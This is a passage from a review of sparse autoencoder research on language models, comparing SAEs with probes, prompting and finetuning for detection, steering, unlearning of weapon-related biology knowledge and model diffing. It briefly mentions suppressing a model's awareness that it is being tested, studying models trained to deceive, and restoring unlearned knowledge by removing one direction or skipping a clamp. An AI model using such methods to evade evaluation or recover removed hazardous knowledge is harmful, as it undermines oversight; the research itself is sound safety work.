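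The two studies are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection. The replication on Llama is therefore important. So is work by the safety organisation Apollo Research, which, according to Smith and colleagues, also found that linear probes detect deception better than SAE probes.

### What could have gone wrong

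Smith and colleagues offered four possible explanations, which have different consequences for SAE research:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then fail this test, which would be a fundamental problem for anyone who wants SAEs to isolate such concepts. The label might also just be vague, but then it is odd that a linear probe generalised so well.
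- The model may have the right concepts, but the SAE may learn them badly. Better training could fix this.
- The SAE may lack some of the directions that matter, so the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has. This too might be fixable.
- Accidental patterns may have latents of their own. If there is a latent for question marks, limiting the probe to a few latents does not stop it from choosing that one. Someone could read the latents' descriptions and remove the irrelevant ones.

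They guessed that the answer was a mixture. The losses from reconstruction support the idea that some directions are missing, since a probe with access to every latent still performed worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an example of a badly learned concept. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test texts into French. The latent's description mentioned living rooms and parlours, but the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A linear probe trained on the same English examples transferred better to French.

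They also tested whether accidental patterns caused the poor results after a shift. For three tasks with this problem, they took the eight best latents, had a language model describe them, and asked another model, OpenAI's o1, to rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latents raised AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, far less than the shift had lowered it. The descriptions were also an imperfect guide to which latents would work. The latent that o1 ranked last for "living room", described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest score of the eight on the French texts.

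Artificial data can separate some of these explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated activations from a known list of features, so every concept it tested was one of the true features. Linear probes still did better, with an average F1 of 0.974 compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had the advantage of correct labels, but the result shows that SAEs can do worse than probes even when each concept is a single feature.

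The prediction itself may have been too optimistic. Smith and colleagues were unsure in retrospect whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of text. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly thought that knowing the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a different objection. The labels define harmful intent as people see it, and a linear probe learns that definition directly. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that captured it correctly could still score worse than the probe. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is the distinction between ground truth about the data and ground truth about the model. The experiments measured how useful SAEs are for catching harmful requests, which requires the human definition,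 rather than how accurately they describe the model.

### DeepMind gives SAE research a lower priority

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would put less effort into fundamental SAE research for the time being. They said their own result would not have been enough to justify this, because detecting harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found much the same across many tasks, and other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simple methods at steering and at removing knowledge. The clear successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases of them beating other methods should not be so hard to find.

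The team still expected SAEs to be useful for some purposes, especially exploring unexplained behaviour, and said others should keep working on them. It wanted that work to focus on the faults that limit SAEs in practice, and much less on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Its own plans included studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and comparing models before and after further training. It also recommended linear probes for monitoring deployed models for unsafe behaviour, because they take little compute.

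### Pooling over the whole prompt

The main counterevidence came from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect prompts related to biological weapons. The classifiers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of its activation on the last token. They did as well as or slightly better than a probe on the model's activations on several sets of synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

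Bricken and colleagues' most striking result came from prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. The SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the probe 0.90, so the latents did generalise better here, as predicted. This SAE's training text was 90% biology. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Max-pooling suits latents because most of them are inactive on most tokens, so the maximum shows whether a latent fired anywhere. A single coordinate of an activation has no such meaning. It varies on every token, and its maximum over a long prompt is mostly noise. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that Bricken and colleagues' pooled baseline was weak for this reason, and tried one that learns which tokens to read:

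score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + aₙ(xₙ·v)

aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / (exp(x₁·q) + … + exp(xₙ·q))

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v and q are directions learned in training. The direction v detects the concept, and q determines how much weight each token gets. In a prompt of ten tokens, if xₜ·q is 3 for one token and 0 for the rest, that token gets about 69% of the weight. This classifier is called an attention probe, after the similar calculation inside language models. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that such pooling might help both kinds of classifier.

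On a random selection of 60 datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2% of the time. With max-pooling, they won 19.6% of the time against last-token baselines, but only 8.7% once the baselines included attention probes, a difference of about half a dozen datasets. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Bricken and colleagues' data, so they could not test whether an attention probe would match the SAE on it.

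In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found a similar pattern on GPT-4o. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and factual errors, but did worse in two of four tests on new kinds of text. They did not try attention probes, but another simple method did at least as well as the SAE probes. They appended a question to each text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the final token's activation. This method takes extra computation for each text, but it needed less training data than the SAE probes and generalised better.

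Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and noted that other favourable results on Gemma models also came from comparisons with last-token baselines. They cautioned against blaming the whole disagreement on baselines, because the studies also differed in their data, classifiers and methods for selecting latents.

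### A win against stronger baselines

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a case where SAE probes beat attention probes too. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the classifiers had to be trained on synthetic messages but work on real ones, in English and Japanese.

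Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained probes to detect personal data from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It tried several classifiers on both the activations and the SAE latents, kept the best for each, and tuned attention probes extensively. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than any of the other probes, and their performance dropped less between synthetic and real text. Prompting the same model to detect personal data gave an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

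The strongest competitor was a small language model, DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire argued for probes over fine-tuning mostly on grounds of convenience, since adding another probe to a model that is already running takes almost no extra computation. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on Rakuten's messages.

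Goodfire suggested several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the task was to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and the SAE's dictionary was smaller relative to the activation size, which may have reduced feature splitting. Much of the text was also in Japanese. On data like the training set, SAE probes won in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone.

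The text used to train each SAE may explain part of this. Goodfire's SAE was trained on Japanese as well as English, and Bricken and colleagues' SAE was trained mostly on biology. The Gemma SAEs, whose "living room" latent failed to detect the French phrase, were trained mainly on English. A practitioner who knows what kind of text to expect can train an SAE on it, but this loses some of the convenience of an off-the-shelf SAE, and a linear probe doesn't require this extra step.

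## Simple baselines win at steering and erasing, 2024–2026

Detecting a concept only requires reading a model's activations. But if an SAE latent stands for something the model represents, turning it up or down should also change the output in a predictable way. In the best-known demonstration, in 2024, Anthropic turned up a single latent and its model Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A prompt can also make a model talk about a bridge, so prompting is a simple baseline for steering.

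### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and other methods that use activations. The tests covered two layers each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent with a matching label. For the methods that need training, a language model wrote 72 texts containing each concept and 72 without it.

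The first task was to detect whether a text contained the concept. Each method scored every token, and the highest token score became the text's score. The average AUROC, the measure also used in the probe studies, was 0.942 for difference in means, 0.940 for linear probes and 0.695 for SAEs. A classifier that only counted words got 0.914, so these texts were not a demanding test of what a model represents, but the SAEs still did badly on them.

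The second task was to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up that builds on the AxBench data, gives the example of listing minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* while steering towards online gambling and casinos. A judge, GPT-4o mini, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

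score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

Here is how some possible answers to the gambling example would score:

| Answer | C | I | F | Ordinary mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the houses and never mentions gambling | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Repeats "casino casino casino" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Lists the houses, with an awkward remark about betting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

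A model that ignored the steering completely would score 1.33 with an ordinary mean, but zero with the harmonic mean. A model steered so hard that it stops making sense also gets zero, so a method needs a steering strength between these extremes. Wu and colleagues used five instructions per concept to choose the strength and five others to measure the result.

The table shows the average detection scores and the steering scores at layer 20 of each model. A dash means Wu and colleagues did not run the test.

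| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | – | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
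| SAE, latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.186 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.091 | 0.108 |

For steering, prompting meant putting a short instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. Finetuning came close to prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one. SAEs scored 0.191, which is what a method would get if about one answer in ten were perfect and the rest scored zero. Wu and colleagues steered with SAEs by adding the latent's direction to the activations. They also tried clamping the latent to a chosen value, but this did worse.

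ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is their own method. It learns one direction w for each concept and uses it for both tasks:

aₜ = ReLU(xₜ·w)

xₜ′ = xₜ + m·w

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, aₜ is the detection score for that token, and m is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts w so that the steered model gives more probability to example answers that contain the concept. A penalty keeps detection scores outside the top k low. Since the size of the change to the activations depends on the detection scores, w has to detect the concept as well as produce it.

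ReFT-r1 detected concepts almost as well as difference in means, and steered better than any other method in the study that adds a single direction. It beat LoRA at layer 20 of the larger model but not at layer 31, where it scored 0.401 to LoRA's 0.580. *AxBench* came with SAE-scale dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions, so that other researchers could use them without training their own.

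### Choosing latents for their effects

Neuronpedia describes a latent by the text that makes it fire. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, objected that this shows what the latent responds to, which may differ from how it affects the output. In their example, a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary". Turning it up moderately did little, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a latent for hair in layer 22 worked much better, and the model continued "She saw a" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

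Arad and colleagues therefore scored latents by their effects. They multiplied a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to produce its output, and listed the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turned the latent up strongly and checked whether those tokens became likely:

P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P with the latent turned up − P without

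where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers and seldom fired on the tokens they promoted.

The next table gives their AxBench results on Gemma 2 9B, alongside the original ones:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
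| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered rerun. The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their filtered latents with the original AxBench figures, which were lower than the rerun's.

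The rerun used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores every answer separately. Averaging first can give a much higher score, even when no single answer both expresses the concept and follows the instruction. Suppose one answer is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers zero, but averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

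Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the SAE's test, while the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 still cover all the concepts, including any that are hard for every method. In an earlier experiment with latents from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Filtering doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards gambling if the gambling latent has a low output score. Arad and colleagues did show that some latents in an SAE steer much better than others, and that a quick test can find them.

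Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums the SAE steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but not as well as prompting. On concept ratings alone, the SAE nearly matched prompting, so the new labels mostly described the latents' effects correctly. Most of the improvement remained when they stopped filtering by output score. However, prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, so the new concepts were probably easier.

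Other studies find that the choice of latents matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that, even before running the model, the closeness of a latent's direction to its neighbours partly predicts how hard the latent is to steer with. The prediction was weaker in deep layers.

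### Whether the comparison was fair

Taking the concepts from SAE labels guarantees that each concept has a latent, but this helps SAEs only if the labels are right. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Poor labels, or poor matches between label and latent, therefore explain most of the gap in detection. Steering did not improve, which fits Arad and colleagues' account, since the new latents were still chosen by what makes them fire.

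Another complaint is that SAEs learn without labels, while most of their competitors train on examples of the concept in question. Labels are an advantage, but they are not enough to explain the results. Linear probes had the same labelled texts and steered worse than SAEs. Supervised steering vectors, which learn a direction by making example answers more probable, also steered worse than SAEs, averaging only 0.026 over the four layers. Prompting steered best, and it needs only the name of the concept, with no examples.

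Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting also works without any knowledge of the model's internals, so its better results cannot show that an SAE describes the model badly. But SAEs also performed worse than ReFT-r1 and difference in means, which act on the same activations.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) provide evidence that a single direction is enough to steer a model fairly well, and that the latents chosen for AxBench mostly did not supply one. They subtracted a model's activations without a prompt from its activations with the prompt to measure what the prompt changes at each token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They then trained a single vector to imitate the prompt.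 Even when added at constant strength in one layer, it scored 0.903 on the 9B model, compared with 0.322 for difference in means and 0.191 for the SAE. The same method scored only 0.311 on the 2B model, but other ways of training a single vector scored about 0.6 there.

Steering is also weak evidence about faithfulness when it works. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms a latent's label because it shows causation rather than just correlation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. It amplified three latents associated with reasoning in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when each latent was amplified separately. The paper does not treat this lack of improvement as reliable evidence that the latents are unrelated to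 reasoning, and it notes that simple changes of wording can raise scores on such tests without involving any reasoning mechanism.

### Newer methods and a broader benchmark

Prompting no longer has the highest AxBench score. Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, A-PSR, changes activations in every layer and learns how strongly to change them at each token. On the benchmark's layer-20 concepts, it scored 0.871 with the 2B model and 1.120 with the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a written description, scored 0.742 and 1.091. Both methods learn from examples of successful steering, and neither uses an SAE. On the 2B model, A-PSR's answers expressed the concept more strongly than those from prompting but were noticeably less relevant.

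In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a benchmark for measuring that trade-off. They tested 23 methods on both sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts from the same kind of SAE labels. Besides the AxBench ratings, they measured general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and more. They averaged eleven kinds of damage into one figure. Any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage.

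For example, A-PSR raised the concept rating on the 2B model by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the rating for relevance to the instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, A-PSR kept 92% and difference in means 46%. The ranking on combined damage gives all eleven measures equal weight, so a user who cares about only some of them might prefer a different method. Activation steering also lets a user adjust the strength continuously, and it can help where a written instruction would be self-defeating, such as when suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

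SAEs did poorly on SteerScope. The comparison across languages leaves out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1 in English. It includes difference in means but neither SAE method. Yang and colleagues chose SAE latents by their association with the concept or by how well the latents detected it, so they did not test selection by output score.

SAEs have done better on other tasks. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combined 100 latents of Gemma 2 9B and beat a prompt in five of seven conditions. Its figures are the best from 34 combinations of settings, subject to a minimum format score, and selecting results this way favours methods with more settings to vary. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's score to test steering towards six levels of thinking from Bloom's educational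 taxonomy. Optimising sparse features beat optimising ordinary activations in the same way at five of the six levels, sometimes narrowly (1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate").

As of late 2026, SAE latents chosen for their effects can match some finetuning methods on a favourable selection of concepts, but they are still far behind prompting and the best trained interventions on the standard AxBench concepts.

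### Removing dangerous knowledge

Steering can also suppress something a model knows, which researchers call unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Gemma 2B, one of their two models, answered 44% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

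The first experiment used a single latent that fired on text about evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. The model switched to a wrong answer, with equal confidence, only when the latent was clamped to about −20 whenever it fired. The latent's highest activation on the biology text was 10.88, so clamping pushed the activations far in the opposite direction rather than just removing the latent's contribution. If the model's knowledge had depended on this latent, setting it to zero should have been enough to change the answer.

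In a wider test on Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues selected latents that fired often on the dangerous biology text but on no more than about 1% of Wikipedia tokens. They compared clamping these latents with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which finetunes a model so that its activations change on dangerous text and stay the same on other text. Clamping 10 to 20 latents removed about as many correct answers as RMU. Clamping did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve considerably.

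In a random control, the original latents still decided when to intervene, but the clamp acted on randomly chosen latents. On Gemma 2 2B this worked much worse than clamping the original latents, so the particular directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B it worked about as well, so the SAE may simply have detected biology questions and then disrupted the model's activations.

RMU is an imperfect standard too. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A for 62% of the questions. Other researchers found that removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations brought back a significant part of the knowledge. Clamping does not change the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the clamp can still get the knowledge. It could only protect a model that people reach through a service its owner controls.

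Research on unlearning with SAEs has continued. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about clamping. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to make unlearning more selective, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) applies SAEs while the model is running.

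## The reply that sparse autoencoders are for discovery, 2025–2026

In the tests of detection, steering and unlearning, researchers chose a concept and then tested how well each method could find, produce or remove it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argued that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better suited to cases where nobody knows which concept to look for. On this view, someone who wants to detect harmful requests should label some and train a probe, while an SAE can suggest candidate concepts to someone who doesn't yet know what makes people click on a headline.

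### Concepts as inputs and outputs

Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to the first task and an output of the second. The concept need not be new, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. One of their examples comes from Lindsey and others, who used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". Intervention experiments supported the idea that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance.

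Proponents of this reply accept that baselines outperform SAEs when the concept is already known. But an SAE's dictionary provides a list of other concepts that might matter, which a probe for one concept does not, and a program can test every entry for relevance to the question.

Errors in the latents also do less harm in discovery. A latent that fires on only some of the headlines that express surprise is a poor detector, but it may be good enough as a source of ideas, because a researcher who reads its description can then label all the headlines for surprise without the latent and check whether surprise predicts clicks.

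This check catches false leads, but it cannot recover a concept the SAE missed, even if an SAE trained with a different random seed would have found it.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider known concepts the more important problem. For example, monitoring a deployed model for a specified kind of misuse requires a detector. They also don't rule out SAEs becoming competitive at such tasks.

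### Question marks in a dataset

The Google DeepMind team that gave SAE research a lower priority had itself used SAEs to discover a flaw in its data. In an early version of their experiment on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and looked at the latents that best separated the two sets. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. When they read the prompts, they realised that every harmful prompt was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless it had read the data by hand.

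But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar findings from an ordinary probe by running it over the kind of text used to train language models and reading the passages it scored highest. If a probe for harmless requests gives its highest scores to unrelated questions, a reader can guess what it has learned. The SAE still has a practical advantage, because each latent comes with its own description, whereas a probe may mix several patterns in one direction. The SAE also need not belong to the model that will use the data, so it can check a dataset intended for a larger model.

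The episode also shows why discovery is hard to score. Nobody had a list of the dataset's faults, so the share that the SAE exposed is unknown. The researchers recognised the question-mark latent as important only after seeing it and checking the prompts. They don't report how long the search took or how many other latents they examined without learning anything, so the method could have produced a hundred bad leads alongside this good one.

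### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The most thorough attempt to count the failures as well is Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five researchers wrote the position paper, so the argument and much of its best evidence come from one group. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome:

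1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole text, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that keeps only a fixed number of latents, usually 20, to find the ones that best predict the outcome.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a latent fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and ask for a description of the difference. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best predicts how strongly the latent fires on a further sample.

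Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". The last step can fail if the description doesn't match the latent. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive value this can lose:

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − p) / q

Here S is the difference in average outcome between texts with the property and texts without it, with outcomes measured from 0 to 1. The value p measures how well the latent matches the description. It is the lower of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. The value q is the share of all texts that don't activate the latent or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is lower.

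Suppose Republicans gave 70% of the speeches on which a latent fires and 40% of the others, so S for the latent is 0.3. If p and q are both 0.9, S for the description is at least 0.3 − 0.11 = 0.19. If p is only 0.6 and q is still 0.9, the possible loss is 0.44, so the formula no longer guarantees that S for the description is above zero. A latent therefore has to be easy to describe as well as predictive.

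The researchers tested the method on three collections: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to random readers, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and US congressional speeches. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per collection. GPT-4o mini then labelled held-out texts, and a hypothesis counted as significant only if it still predicted the outcome alongside the method's other 19, at a threshold corrected for testing 20 at once. This penalises both spurious and redundant hypotheses. The costs below are for the speeches, at January 2025 prices, and the last column divides each cost by the number of significant hypotheses.

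| Method | How it proposes hypotheses | Significant, all three (of 60) | Significant, speeches (of 20) | Cost | Cost per significant hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Describes SAE latents | 45 | 15 | $1.29 | $0.09 |
| HypotheSAEs, one description per latent | As above, without choosing the best of three | – | 14 | $0.15 | $0.01 |
| NLParam | Describes the neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome | 24 | 8 | $69.92 | $8.74 |
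| BERTopic | Groups similar texts and labels each group | 23 | 10 | $0.19 | $0.02 |
| HypoGeniC | Shows a language model labelled examples | 20 | 5 | $11.02 | $2.20 |

The full version of HypotheSAEs produced the most findings, but BERTopic cost less per finding. Without the step of choosing between descriptions, HypotheSAEs cost even less per finding and produced only one fewer than the full version.

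The comparison's setup partly favoured HypotheSAEs. To limit costs, NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training texts, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. HypoGeniC also proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than GPT-4o. These restrictions don't fully explain HypotheSAEs' advantage, since on headlines every method used the full training set and HypotheSAEs still had 15 significant hypotheses to NLParam's 5. But the language models date from 2024, and stronger ones might propose better hypotheses directly.

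To find out what the SAE contributed, Movva and colleagues removed it and applied the rest of the procedure to individual coordinates of the embeddings. This gave 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, more than any of the rival methods. Adding the SAE raised the number to 45, while the hypotheses' combined predictive power hardly changed (0.706 without the SAE, 0.717 with it). Most of the benefit came from SAE latents being easier to describe accurately. The average F1 between descriptions and what they described was 0.84 for SAE latents and 0.55 for embedding coordinates. The SAE divided roughly the same predictive information into more parts that a language model could describe.

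A statistically significant hypothesis can still be uninteresting. On the reviews, HypoGeniC had slightly more predictive power than HypotheSAEs, partly because of hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. Three computational social scientists from outside the team therefore rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches, presented in random order across methods. They judged 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and clear, compared with 7 from BERTopic, the next best method.

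These results don't measure what the method missed, so the team ran another test on Wikipedia articles. They defined the outcome as belonging to any of five chosen topics, so the correct topics were known in advance. HypotheSAEs found two topics exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three hypotheses were too narrow or too broad. For example, it proposed roads in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast. BERTopic missed one topic, historical battles, entirely.

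This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for studying text, but weaker evidence that they describe models correctly. The hypotheses concern readers, diners and politicians, and the researchers checked them against clicks, ratings and party membership. A latent that led to a true hypothesis about headlines would be a success even if the embedding model did not represent the concept in that hypothesis. Social scientists have built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the regression to account for conditions the researcher specifies, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE concepts with formal tests of many hypotheses at once.

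Discovery can also be evaluated without a list if its results feed into something measurable. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to choose training images that contain rare concepts, then measured the accuracy of the resulting classifier. When trained on 10% of a bird dataset with many misleading backgrounds, the classifier reached 68.6% accuracy on the group it handled worst, compared with 61.0% for the best competing method, which also used SAE concepts. The advantage did not hold for every dataset and sample size.

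### Differences between two models' answers

When a developer releases a new version of a model, users may want to know what has changed without deciding in advance what to test. Researchers call this model diffing. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) diffed models by feeding their answers to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had an SAE. They counted how often each latent fired on each model's answers and had a language model summarise the largest differences. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

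For their baselines, Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to compare the answers directly. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. They also hid ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model asked to find correlations succeeded only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

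In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between models, using an improved baseline. In this baseline, a language model listed the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. A program grouped similar differences, and a language model turned each group into one hypothesis. The researchers compared the baseline with an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method.

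They also changed the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had measured how much more often one model showed the behaviour than the other. Suppose one hypothesis applies to 10% of prompts and always names the right model, while another applies to every prompt and names the right model 55% of the time. Both give a difference of 10 percentage points, although the second is barely better than a coin toss. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported two numbers, measured by a language-model judge on 500 new prompts:

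frequency = share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour more in one model's answer

accuracy = share of those prompts on which it is the model that the hypothesis names

The two methods were about equal on both numbers in all three comparisons. Their hypotheses also got similar ratings for how interesting they were, though from language models rather than people. The comparisons did not measure cost, so the SAE method may still be a cheaper way to get similar results.

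| Models compared | What both methods found | Differences between the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after finetuning on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Only the baseline noticed that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after finetuning to assume that the user is female | Shorter, worse answers; neither found the assumption | The baseline noticed factual errors, the SAE patterns at the end of the text |
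| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | The baseline described organised information, the SAE pipe and hyphen characters |

The result for Gemini is easy to trust because the researchers could count the tables, and the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The second row is a clear miss, which the researchers could recognise only because they knew what the finetuning was for. They later found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so no method that reads only answers could have found it. There is no similar record of what the Gemini models' training was for, and Kempf and colleagues say that their scores cannot show which real differences went undetected.

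The SAE in these experiments analyzes only the text that the models output. The Gemma result suggests that access to the changed model's own activations might matter more than the choice between an SAE and a language model.

### Reading a model's finetuning from its activations

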